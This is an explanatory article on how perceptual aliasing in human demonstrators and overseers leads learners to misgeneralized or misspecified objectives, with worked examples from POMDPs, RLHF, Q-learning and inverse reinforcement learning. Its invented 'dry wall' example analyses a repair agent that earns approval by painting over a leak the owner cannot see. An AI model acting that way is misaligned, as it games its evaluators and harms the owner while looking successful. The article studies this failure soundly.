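# Perceptual aliasing in human demonstrators and overseers as a source of misgeneralized objectives

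## The basic concepts of perceptual aliasing and learning from people

Perceptual aliasing occurs when two different situations look the same to an observer. A glass of water and a glass of clear vinegar are aliased for someone who can look but not smell. The term comes from research on learning machines, where the observer is the machine, but it also applies to the people who teach machines. They teach by demonstrating what to do and by approving or rejecting what the machine has done, and both depend on what the teacher can perceive. If a machine can detect a difference that its teacher cannot, the teacher treats both situations alike when giving examples and verdicts. The machine may then learn an objective that the teacher never had.

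### States, observations and aliasing

A *state* is everything about a situation that matters for what happens next and for how good it is. An *observation* is the part of the state that a given person or machine receives. In a plumbing job, the state includes the condition of the pipe inside the wall, while someone standing in the room observes only the plaster. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reward* is the value of a single state or step, and *return* is the total over a whole course of behaviour. Later rewards often count for less in that total. Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, use the common form, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

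return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high expected return. The simplest mathematical models of the problem assume that the learner sees the state. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the decision-maker receives only observations. Since one observation may be consistent with several states, the decision-maker has to work with a *belief*, the probabilities it assigns to the possible states.

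O(s) denotes the observation that a particular observer receives in state s. Two states s1 and s2 are aliased for that observer if O(s1) = O(s2). The relevant case here is a pair of states that are aliased for the person but not for the machine.

Whitehead and Ballard introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for a block-stacking program that confused its own states. Their definition also covered a single state that produces several internal representations. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing*, which builds on their work, adds the useful condition that the indistinguishable situations must call for different responses. Its example is a robot that sees only forward and has to decide whether to back up, when the answer depends on whether a battery charger is behind it. If the charger didn't affect the decision, the robot's failure to see it would be harmless. The survey *Reinforcement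 Learning* lists "incomplete perception" and "hidden state" as other names for the same problem. *Fast exploration and learning of latent graphs with aliased observations* (2023) describes aliasing as the special case of a POMDP in which a known observation function maps several states to the same observation.

A person and a machine can each lack information that the other has. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes the world as a list of yes-or-no features, some visible to the human and some to the machine. Four features make 16 possible states. A human who sees only the first two features can sort those states into only four groups, and a machine that sees only the last two sorts them into a different set of four. The paper's examples include a driver who does not know about a hidden driveway ahead and an automated car that has no information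 about a sports event under way nearby.

### Learning from demonstrations

In *imitation learning*, a person (the *demonstrator*) performs a task, and training adjusts the machine's policy to reproduce the recorded actions. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) instead uses the recordings to estimate the reward the person was pursuing, then looks for a policy that earns as much of that reward as possible. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 100 robotics papers, compares the two approaches. Imitation needs no theory of how people choose, but it copies their mistakes and transfers badly to new conditions. Learning the reward can transfer better because it aims at the reason for the behaviour, but it requires a lot of data and an assumption about how the person's actions relate to their goals.

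Imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) share a weakness, because the person acts on what they perceive while the machine pairs each action with what it perceives. For example, a householder who cannot tell condensation from a leak may wipe down every damp patch, while the robot learning from them has a moisture probe that can tell the two apart. If the robot learns by imitation, it learns to wipe leaks. If it uses IRL and its designers assume that the householder knew what the probe detects, it makes the worse mistake of inferring that the householder does not mind leaks. Researchers use the term *imitation gap* for the failure that arises when demonstrator and learner receive different observations.

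### Learning from approval

People can often judge a result that they would struggle to produce themselves. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a widely used method for fine-tuning language models, relies on this ability. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps. First, a person (the *overseer* or *evaluator*) judges samples of the machine's behaviour, most often by picking the better of two. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which predicts those judgments as numerical scores. Finally, the reward model replaces the person as judge, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy until its behaviour scores well.

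Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is *Boltzmann rationality*: people choose better options more often, with random errors that become rarer as the gap between the options grows. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, state it for two courses of behaviour A and B with returns G(A) and G(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

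This is the Bradley–Terry formula. The number β measures how reliable the person is, from random choice at β = 0 to near-perfect consistency when β is large. With β = 1, the person picks each of two equally good options half the time, an option whose return is higher by 2 about 88% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 5 more than 99% of the time. A developer can also use the formula in reverse to calculate the difference in return from how often each option is chosen. With enough comparisons, the developer can recover every return up to a constant added to all of them, which doesn't affect which policy is best.

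In theory, comparisons are enough to find the best policy, but only if the overseer sees the full state and people really choose in this way. Lang and colleagues accept that people do not, and regard the assumption as optimistic because real evaluators would probably cause problems at least as bad.

A comparison records which option a person preferred but not by how much, so a learner has to infer the strength of the preference from how often the person's choices vary. Casper and colleagues give an example in which option A is always worth 1 to an evaluator. Option B is worth 10, but the evaluator overlooks its merit 60% of the time and scores it at zero. A wins 60% of the comparisons, even though the evaluator's flawed scores for B still average 4.

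### The dry wall

An invented example shows how aliasing affects approval. A home-repair agent finds a damp wall with a leaking pipe behind it. It can fix the pipe, which costs 3 and is worth 10 to the owner, or paint over the damp, which costs 1 and is worth −10 because the leak keeps rotting the house. The wall looks dry after either job. The agent has access to the pipe, but the owner sees only the wall and the bill.

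(The bill could give the game away to an owner who knew what plumbing costs. Assume that this owner does not, and draws no conclusion from the price.)

The owner sees a dry wall and believes with 90% probability that the agent fixed the pipe. The owner therefore values the result at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8, whichever job the agent did. Subtracting the costs gives the scores that a reward model would learn.

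| | Fix the pipe | Paint over the damp |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 10 | −10 |
| Visible cost | 3 | 1 |
| True score | 7 | −11 |
| What the owner sees | Dry wall | Dry wall |
| Owner's approval | 8 | 8 |
| Learned score | 5 | 7 |

An agent that maximizes the learned score paints instead of repairing. Painting scores 2 points higher than an honest repair but leaves the owner 18 points worse off. With β = 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula, the owner prefers the painted job in about 88% of comparisons. An owner who could see behind the plaster would choose the repair almost every time.

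Painting still scores higher than fixing if the owner is more suspicious. If the owner believes with probability p that the pipe is fixed, approval is 20p − 10 for both jobs. At p = 0.5, the learned scores are −3 for fixing and −1 for painting. At p = 0, when the owner is convinced that every dry wall hides a leak, they are −13 and −11. Painting always scores 2 higher, which is the difference in cost. Aliased outcomes produce the same observation, and approval depends on the observation, so they always get equal approval and the one with the lower cost scores higher whatever the owner believes.

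This reasoning assumes that the owner applies the same belief to every dry wall. An owner who knew each agent's habits could rate the walls of a known painter lower. Lang and colleagues consider the corresponding case of an evaluator who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, but they call it unrealistic.

The harm also depends on what each repair costs. If painting cost more than plumbing, someone who couldn't tell the two apart would still end up with good repairs. Aliasing is dangerous when the real thing takes more money or effort than its imitation, which is unfortunately the usual case.

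Better information helps, and even a little can be enough. Suppose the owner buys a damp meter that never gives a false alarm but catches only one painted wall in eight. A painted wall that sets off the meter now earns −10 instead of roughly 8, which lowers the average approval for painting by about 2.3 points. Painting saves only 2 points, so fixing the pipe now scores higher. Partial information like this is enough provided that the outcomes differ enough in value and the agent cannot fool the meter.

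### Misspecification and misgeneralization

The agent in this example learns the wrong objective because the owner rewarded the wrong thing, but an agent can also learn the wrong objective when every reward was right. The dry wall can illustrate either failure, depending on what happened in training.

Suppose that the agent had no paint during training. Every wall the owner approved had a sound pipe behind it, and every wall the owner rejected was still damp. The owner's judgments were correct, but the objectives "pipe fixed" and "wall dry" fit them equally well. An agent that learned "wall dry" behaves correctly until someone gives it paint. This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which the training signal is correct wherever people gave it, but the agent learns a different objective that fits the signal equally well.

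Now suppose the agent had paint all along, and the owner approved the painted walls along with the repaired ones. The data then contradict "pipe fixed" and support "wall dry". This is *reward misspecification*, in which the training signal itself rewards something other than what the owner wanted. More data of the same kind would reinforce the error.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of misgeneralization. They trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran capably to the end of the level. An early version of the paper called this an "objective robustness failure". The name "goal misgeneralization" comes from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*,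 who extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. They distinguish it from "specification gaming", in which the feedback is incorrect, because in goal misgeneralization the feedback is correct but consistent with more than one goal. Their definition uses "goal" to describe behaviour and does not require the machine to represent a goal internally.

It can be hard to tell which failure has occurred. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained on human preferences, which gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. If training had covered mostly innocent questions, "give an informative answer" would have fit the feedback as well as the intended goal did, and the advice would be a case of misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) speculatively presents it as one. But the evaluators had instructions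 to prioritize helpfulness over harmlessness, so they might have approved such advice. Shah and colleagues leave the question open, because the answer depends on what people approved in training, which the model's output alone does not show.

Recent work keeps the distinction but uses slightly different terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "goal misspecification" when the goal given to a system is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, and "goal misgeneralisation" when a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Many authors call the first a failure of "outer" alignment and the second a failure of "inner" alignment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur in the same system. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that some misspecification is inevitable because a reward model learned from feedback is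 always a proxy for what people prefer.

When two objectives fit the training signal equally well, something else must determine which one the agent learns. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck et al., 2026) analyses an idealized model that mixes several fixed policies, where training changes only the weight on each. Policies that score below the best lose nearly all their weight. Among policies tied for best, one that starts with more weight increases its lead. If real training works at all like this, an agent that initially leans slightly towards "wall dry", perhaps because walls are easier to detect than pipes, will lean further that way during training, even if the feedback contains no errors.

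The standard remedy is more varied training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This worked because the game computes the reward correctly wherever the coin is. The owner of the damp wall has no such source of correct rewards. Adding painted walls to the training data would separate the two objectives only if the owner rejected those walls. The owner cannot tell which walls are painted, so the remedy for misgeneralization would produce misspecification. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more elaborate method, which trains a policy to minimize its largest shortfall from the best achievable result. This method also requires a signal that measures the shortfall correctly.

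### Where a person's signal can go wrong

The owner's problem was what the owner could see. A human signal can also go wrong because of what the person believes or what the person manages to do. These three sources of error need different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them, although a real evaluator may be affected by all three at once.

A person can miss things even when no wall or camera angle hides them. Casper and colleagues observe that someone who has all the information but too little time or attention to take it in is, in effect, a partial observer.

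People can observe something accurately and still misunderstand it. A homeowner with a damp meter may read the number correctly but wrongly think it is normal for an old house. An explanation of the reading might help, but a better meter would not. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies examples of this kind, in which people observe all of the AI's behaviour but their feedback still depends on how they understand it.

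Finally, a person may see and understand the situation and still give the wrong signal. An owner who knows that the pipe is leaking may click the wrong button, and a plumber demonstrating the repair may overtighten the joint. Boltzmann rationality allows for such slips if they are random, since random slips average out over many comparisons, but it does not allow for habitual mistakes. Evaluators often earn a fixed sum per item, which encourages them to cut corners, and Casper and colleagues warn that mistakes can be correlated across evaluators. Hiring more evaluators who share a habit does not correct the mistake.

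## A block-stacking learner that confused its own states

Perceptual aliasing got its name from a case with no human teacher. Whitehead and Ballard simulated a robot facing piles of coloured blocks on a conveyor belt. The program controlling the robot received 5,000 points whenever it picked up a green block. Describing every block fully would have produced far too many states to learn about, so they let the program attend to only two blocks at a time.

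The program used two markers, which worked like pointers. One marked the block that the hand would act on, and the other was only for looking. For each marked block, the program received the colour, the number of blocks stacked above it and a few other facts. It also received a list of the colours present in the scene and a signal for whether the hand was holding something. These inputs totalled 20 bits. The program received no information about an unmarked block except its colour, which appeared in the list.

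To reach a buried green block, the robot had to clear the blocks above it. When a marker was on the green block, the program's input showed how many blocks were above it. When both markers were elsewhere, a green block under one other block could produce the same 20 bits as a green block under three. The program therefore had to learn where to place its markers as well as how to move the blocks, and it could not easily learn either without the other.

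### One stored value for two states

The program used a form of *Q-learning*, a standard method that stores an estimated return for each combination of observation and action. After taking action a on observation x, receiving reward r and arriving at observation x′, the basic method updates its estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γ max Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

The maximum is over the actions b available next, and α sets the size of the correction. The quantity in square brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the learner's previous estimate and the one its latest experience supports. Apart from some random exploration, the learner takes the action with the highest estimate.

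Whitehead and Ballard used a simpler task than block stacking to show how aliasing affects this method. Seven positions, s0 to s6, lie in a row, with a goal worth 5,000 just beyond s6. The correct action is always to move right. With γ = 0.8, each extra step from the goal multiplies a position's value by 0.8. Suppose s2 and s5 look the same, so the learner stores a single value V for both.

A learner that always moves right passes through each of them once per trial, so V gives them equal weight. After s5 comes s6, which is worth 5,000. After s2 comes s3, whose value depends on s4, whose value depends in turn on V. This gives

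V = ½(0.8 × 5,000) + ½(0.8³ × V)

and V comes to about 2,688. The other values follow from it.

| | s0 | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1,311 | 1,638 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Learned value | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 5,000 |

The error has spread to s0, s1, s3 and s4, even though the learner can identify each of these states correctly. It also makes the learner turn back at s3, where moving right leads to a position with a learned value of 2,151 and moving left leads to one with 2,688. The higher value comes from s5, but moving left from s3 always leads to s2.

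While the learner moves back and forth between s2 and s3, it rarely reaches s5, so the shared value falls until moving right looks better again. The learner then starts reaching s5, which raises the shared value and brings the mistake back. Whitehead and Ballard found that the learner drifts away from the best policy even if it starts there, and oscillates without settling.

Moving right was correct in both of the confused positions, so aliasing can do damage even when the aliased states call for the same action, if their values differ. Whitehead and Ballard therefore count an internal state as "consistent" only if the situations it represents share both a best action and the value of taking it.

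Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, worked out where Q-learning ends up in general. If the learner explores in a fixed way that keeps trying every action, its estimates converge to the solution of

Q(X, a) = Σ P(s | X, a) [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(X′ | s, a) max Q(X′, b)]

Here X is an observation and s is a hidden state. The weight P(s | X, a) is how often the learner is in s when it sees X and does a. These weights depend on how the learner behaves during training, so two learners that explore differently can end up with different values for the same action. If both could see the full state, they would end up with the same values as long as they kept trying every action in every state.

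### When the hidden states need opposite actions

Singh and colleagues also give a two-state example of how much harm aliasing can do. Both states produce the same observation. In state 1, action A gives a reward of R and leads to state 2, while action B gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. In state 2, B gives R and leads back to state 1, while A gives −R and leaves the state unchanged.

Let R be 10. A learner that tries A and B equally often gets 10 from each action half the time and −10 the other half, so both estimates settle at 0. The learner has taken the right action thousands of times, but its stored values don't show when it was right.

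With γ = 0.9, the possible policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Payoffs | Return |
|---|---|---|
| See the state and act correctly | 10 at every step | 100 |
| Always take the same action, with a lucky start | 10 once, then −10 forever | −80 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 0 on average | 0 |
| Alternate A and B, with an unlucky start | −10 once, then 10 forever | 80 |

A *memoryless* policy chooses actions based only on the current observation. Singh and colleagues drew several conclusions about such policies from this example. Because R can be arbitrarily large, failing to distinguish just two states can reduce the learner's reward by an unlimited amount. Choosing at random can be arbitrarily better than every fixed choice and still arbitrarily worse than seeing the state. Alternating between the actions does much better than tossing a coin, but it isn't memoryless, because the learner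 has to keep track of which action comes next.

Randomizing is therefore a weak remedy. McCallum, in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a randomized policy turns into a random walk when many states are aliased, and is a poor choice where a wrong action could do harm. Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard, a result by Michael Littman that *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites. However, the same paper notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks.

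### Avoiding the ambiguous states

In Whitehead and Ballard's own remedy, the program shifted its looking marker four times before each move of the hand, collecting up to five different views of the same pile. It then chose the view and action with the highest estimated return. They called this choice the "lion" because it took the lion's share of the credit or blame for what followed.

If the outcome was at least as good as predicted, the program updated the lion's estimate in the usual way. If the outcome fell short, the program reset the estimate to zero. The reasoning is that in a world without chance, the estimate for an accurate view eventually stops being too high. The estimate for an aliased view averages good and bad situations, so it must sometimes be too high, and the program then stops relying on that view.

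They tested this on 1,000 piles of four blocks, each containing one green block. At first the program nearly always reached its 30-step limit without succeeding. By the end it failed on fewer than 5% of piles overall, and on about 10% of those with three blocks on top of the green one. It learned the easy piles first and built on them. Some aliasing remained, however. In the hardest situations the lion's value estimate was still too high about 45% of the time, partly because one overestimate near the goal caused others in earlier steps.

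The *lion algorithm* works only in a deterministic world. If a stack tipped over by chance even once, the program could discard a good view, and then the views leading up to it. The algorithm also requires at least one unambiguous view of every situation. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who has to remember hearing the exit bell until the next stop, because looking around at the stop won't show that it rang.

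They also noticed a problem with human teachers. Suppose someone gives the program "hot" and "cold" hints early in training and then leaves. Without the hints, rewards would fall short of predictions, so the algorithm would treat everything it had learned from the teacher as aliased and erase it. They suggested lowering an estimate slightly instead of resetting it to zero.

### Adding memory

A learner that remembers the exit bell can tell apart two moments that look identical. Lonnie Chrisman's *perceptual distinctions approach* (1992) built such a memory by learning a probabilistic model of the world and splitting one internal state into several when the statistics justified it. He tested it on a simulated spacecraft docking task in which some sensors gave wrong readings 30% of the time. Unlike the lion algorithm, the approach could handle randomness, but McCallum reports that it took almost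 8,000 steps to learn the task.

A learner could go on splitting states forever, since no two moments are exactly alike. In *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, McCallum (1993) proposed splitting a state only when doing so helps predict return, and called these useful splits "utile distinctions". McCallum's later method, Nearest Sequence Memory, stored raw experience and looked up the past moments whose recent history best matched the present. It learned a good docking policy in under 1,000 steps, though not quite the best one.

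The rule was most useful when the learner could ignore much of what it sensed. In *Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum applied it to a simulated driver in highway traffic who could look in only one direction at a time. The driver lost 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point whenever a faster one honked from behind, and gained 0.1 for clear progress. The sensors had more than 2,500 possible readings, and some decisions depended on the last three. Representing every sequence of three readings would have required over 15 billion internal states. McCallum's program, U-Tree, used only 143 and drove better than a policy that an expert had spent two hours writing.

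### Keeping a belief over states

A learner with a model of the world can summarize its whole history as a belief. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, give the standard update, which follows from Bayes' rule. If the current belief is b, the agent takes action a and then observes o, the new probability of each state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(a, s′, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

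T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The sum is over all the states s the agent might have been in. O(a, s′, o) is the probability of observing o on arriving in s′ after action a. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Their example has four squares in a row, numbered 0 to 3, with the goal at square 2. The agent can tell only whether it is at the goal, so the other three squares look the same to it. Suppose it is equally likely to be in square 0, 1 or 3. If it moves right and does not find the goal, it cannot have started in square 1. It is now either in square 1 (having come from 0) or in square 3 (having bumped into the wall), each with probability ½. If it moves right again without finding the goal, it can conclude that it is in square 3.

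An agent can also use its beliefs to decide when more information is worth a penalty. In another of their problems, a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a reward behind the other. Listening carries a small penalty and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. If the agent hears the tiger on the left once, the tiger is 85% likely to be there. If it hears the tiger there twice in a row, the probability rises to about 97%. The best policy they found is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the door on the other side.

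The update requires T and O, so someone has to supply a model of the world or the agent has to learn one. Planning with beliefs also takes a lot of computation. The largest problem Cassandra and colleagues tried had only 23 states, and their algorithm took almost half an hour.

### Recurrent networks and transformers

Many current systems use a neural network as memory. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from step to step and updates it with each observation. A transformer takes in a stretch of past observations and actions and learns which of them matter for the present choice. In both cases training favours whatever use of the history earns more reward, so designers don't have to list the hidden states or specify T and O. Long-Ji Lin had already trained a recurrent network of this kind by 1993, and McCallum compared Nearest Sequence Memory with it.

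A network can still fail to remember enough, and *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (2024) offers a way to detect this. It compares two estimates of the same return, one based on the stored value of the next observation and the other on the rewards that followed. The two agree when observations reveal the full state. In the row of seven positions, they are 2,688 and 3,024 for the merged state, and the gap shows that the observations hide part of the state. A particular policy may produce no gap, but the paper's theorem suggests that small changes to the policy will almost surely reveal one.

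### Why a person's aliasing causes no surprise

These ways of detecting aliasing all depend on rewards that vary with the hidden difference. The learner with two states predicts 0 and receives 10 or −10, which is evidence that its states leave something out. Jodogne and Piater (2007) built a program on this principle in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*. It begins by treating every camera image as the same. Wherever its prediction errors vary too much, it adds the visual feature that best accounts for the variation. In a simulated maze, it selected 200 of 2,298 available features without being told which places it had confused. The maze gave 100 points at the exits and none elsewhere, regardless of whether the program could tell its location.

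In the damp-wall example, the reward comes instead from the owner, whose approval is 8 whether the home-repair agent fixed the pipe or painted over the damp. The agent can distinguish the two cases, but it learns to predict 8 and receives 8 in both, so the lion algorithm would find no shortfall to penalize. McCallum's test would compare approval after repairs with approval after paint jobs, find no difference and discard the distinction. If the test also counted the visible costs, it would keep the distinction, but the agent would then use it to choose paint, which scores 2 points higher.

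More memory would let the agent recall exactly which walls it had painted, but the owner approved of those too. Updating the agent's beliefs would not help, because it is already certain about the pipe.

Real approval is less regular than this, and an owner who sometimes clicks the wrong button will cause prediction errors. But those slips happen with repaired and painted walls alike, so the condition of the pipe does not help to predict them. The agent would get an informative prediction error only if the damp came back through the paint while the owner was still giving feedback. Approval would then depend on the pipe, and the methods in this section could detect that. Otherwise the rewards are consistent with the owner's mistake, and a learner that predicts them perfectly has also learned the mistake.

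## Inferring what uninformed people want from where they walk

A machine that learns from demonstrations can sometimes avoid learning the demonstrator's mistakes by accounting for what that person knew. If someone eats at restaurant A without realizing that restaurant B is open, the choice is weak evidence that they prefer A to B. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that uses simulated people's walks to restaurants to estimate their tastes, their beliefs and their weakness for temptation all at once.

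### One walk to restaurant A

In an invented example, a navigation app watches a person walk to restaurant A. The app knows that A and B are both open. Beforehand, the person is equally likely to prefer either one. Everyone who prefers A goes to A. Of those who prefer B, 40% don't know that it is open, so they go to A as well. To them, a town where B is open looks the same as a town where it is closed. By Bayes' rule,

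P(prefers B | went to A) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.2 / 0.7 ≈ 29%

An app that assumes everyone knows what is open would replace the 0.4 with 0 and conclude that the person certainly prefers A.

The difference matters once the app starts giving directions. Suppose a meal is worth 10 at the person's preferred restaurant and 4 at the other. The two versions of the app calculate the following expected values.

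| Action | App that allows for ignorance | App that assumes full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the person to A | 8.3 | 10 |
| Direct the person to B | 5.7 | 4 |
| Mention that both are open | 10 | 10 |

The app that allows for ignorance gains 1.7 by mentioning B, so it will do so unless the interruption is very annoying. The app that assumes full knowledge calculates no benefit from mentioning B, so if the interruption is at all annoying, it will only direct the person to A. It will do the same in another town where a branch of B is next door. The person follows the directions, never finds out about B, and keeps turning up at A as the app predicted. The app gives ignorance a probability of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise, so no later observation will correct the assumption.

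If the app allowed for random errors, it would no longer assign zero probability to a preference for B, but it would still become wrongly confident after several walks. Suppose it assumes that people who prefer B go to A by accident 40% of the time, independently each day. After one walk to A, there is still a 29% chance that the person prefers B. After five walks, the chance falls to about 1%, because five accidents in a row are unlikely. But someone who doesn't know about B on Monday probably doesn't know about it on Friday either. If the ignorance lasts all week, five walks are no more evidence than one, and the chance should still be 29%. Evans and colleagues give this as a reason to model false beliefs explicitly rather than as noise.

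### A program that infers tastes and beliefs together

Their program starts with a model of how a walker decides. The walker has a utility for each restaurant and a belief about which ones are open, and updates that belief on seeing an open or closed door. The probability of each action is

P(action) ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

This is Boltzmann rationality with α in place of β. The walker calculates expected utility from their own belief about the town, not from its true state.

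Walkers can also be impatient. A reward of u after a delay of d steps counts as u / (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a walker five steps from a donut worth 6 prefers a cafe meal worth 10 that is two steps farther away (1.25 against 1). At the donut store's door, the same walker prefers the donut (6 against 3.3). Evans and colleagues call walkers "Naive" if they don't foresee this reversal and "Sophisticated" if they do and plan around it.

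The program then considers many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and noise, calculates how likely each is to produce the observed walk, and weights them by Bayes' rule. All values within a fixed range start out equally likely.

In one scene, the walker sets off on the shortest path to a vegetarian cafe but turns into a donut store. This is odd even for someone who wanted donuts, because another branch was closer to the start. The walker may have given in to temptation, preferred the farther branch, or not known that the nearer one was open. In another scene, the walker takes a long route to the cafe, past a noodle shop that is closed. The walker may be trying to avoid the donuts, or may have wanted noodles and thought the shop was open.

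One walk can't settle which explanation is right, so the program's output links beliefs to tastes. The detour suggests a strong liking for noodles if the walker was confident that the noodle shop was open, but it provides no information about noodles if the walker thought the shop was closed.

These walkers are imaginary and have no true preferences to check against, so Evans and colleagues compared the program with human observers. They showed each of 71 people one of the two scenes and asked for written explanations. These people did not know how well informed the walker was. In both scenes, people and the program agreed on the three leading explanations, and explanations based on false beliefs or simple preferences ranked above those based on temptation. In another experiment, the researchers told 120 people that the walker knew everything relevant and showed them two earlier walks that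 suggested the walker liked the cafe. This group rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

A third experiment tested temptation rather than ignorance. The walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that the walker preferred the cafe, and 54% of 50 people agreed, a thin majority with a margin of error of 7 points. The agreement across the experiments is evidence that the program's inferences from simple walks are much like people's, but people can be wrong about each other. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgment as a priority.

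### When the learner knows what the demonstrator saw

The program had to guess the walker's beliefs, but a learner with a record of what the demonstrator observed can calculate the demonstrator's beliefs. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes the problem of an expert who sees only part of the world from that of a learner who sees only part of the demonstration. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) develops methods for the first problem.

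They start with a POMDP that is complete except for its reward function, and look for a reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal. The learner must know

- how actions change the state,
- how likely each observation is in each state,
- the probabilities of the possible starting states, and the discount factor,
- either the expert's whole policy or a record of the expert's actions and observations.

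It must also assume that the expert acts optimally. Given a record, the learner repeats the expert's belief updates step by step and values each action by its expected reward under the expert's belief b:

R(b, a) = Σ b(s) R(s, a)

A walker who thinks B has only a 5% chance of being open has little reason to go there, even if they love the food. Their going to A instead is then no evidence that they dislike B's food.

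Many rewards fit any behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, since it makes every policy optimal. Choi and Kim therefore prefer rewards that make the expert's policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin and that have few non-zero entries. To learn from recorded behaviour, their algorithms repeatedly pick a candidate reward, find the best policy for it, compare that policy with the expert's, and adjust the reward. This is slow because each round requires solving a POMDP, which took about 79% of the computing time on average.

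One test was the two-door tiger problem, where the agent receives −1 for listening, 10 for opening the right door and −100 for meeting the tiger. After a rescaling that didn't affect the best policy, the learned reward gave 5.68 for the right door instead of 10, but it still led to exactly the expert's behaviour. Another reward was numerically closer to the true one but gave the agent 3.05 for listening. Its best policy earned only 1.02 under the true reward, compared with the expert's 1.93. A learned reward with the wrong numbers can therefore still be useful if it leads to the right choices.

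A learner can reproduce the expert's behaviour without finding the expert's goal. In a maze called Heaven/Hell, the expert first visits a priest to find out which of two squares is heaven, then goes there. The true reward depends only on reaching heaven or hell. The learner instead inferred a reward for moving in particular directions in particular squares, and Choi and Kim note that this reward describes the expert's route exactly. If a sign at the entrance showed heaven's location, such a reward might still favour visiting the priest.

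Choi and Kim's method also has many requirements. One is that the expert starts with the correct probabilities and updates them perfectly, so the expert can be uncertain but not misinformed. The method doesn't handle a walker who is sure that B is closed when it usually opens, unless the learner knows about the mistaken belief. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (2021) still assumes that the learner has the expert's beliefs or can reconstruct them. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) reduces the data required by also giving the learner a formal description of the task.

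If the learner does know the odds a person faced, uncertainty can make the person's preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves this for yes-or-no decisions in which the person weighs one kind of mistake against another. Suppose a plumber opens up a wall when the chance of a leak is 20% but not when it is 15%. The plumber must consider a needless hole to be between about 0.18 and 0.25 times as bad as a missed leak. A plumber who always knew where the leaks were would never face that trade-off, so their choices wouldn't reveal how bad they considered one mistake relative to the other.

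### Reconstructing beliefs with language models

Usually nobody has recorded what a person saw. Recent methods use language models to fill in the missing parts. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula for the joint inference, which in simplified form is

P(goal, beliefs | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(beliefs | what was visible) × P(actions | goal, beliefs)

Evans and colleagues had to write out the possible goals and beliefs by hand. A language model can propose them and estimate the probabilities.

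*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) infers a walker's tastes in another restaurant task. The walker passes an open Chinese restaurant and heads for a Japanese one without being able to see whether it is open. It is closed, so the walker goes back and eats Chinese food. The sensible inference is that the walker likes Japanese food best and Chinese food second. OpenAI's GPT-4o proposed 20 hypotheses about the walker's tastes and estimated how likely each move was under each hypothesis, given what the walker could see at the time. The method then combined these estimates using Bayes' rule.

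This method gave the correct hypothesis a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o gave it 1.2% when answering directly and 11.9% when told to think step by step. Two other prompting methods raised the probability that the walker preferred Chinese food, the same mistake made by the app that assumes full knowledge. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the walker turned back anyway, the method gave the hypothesis only 0.3%, so its answer depended on what the walker had learned and not just on the route.

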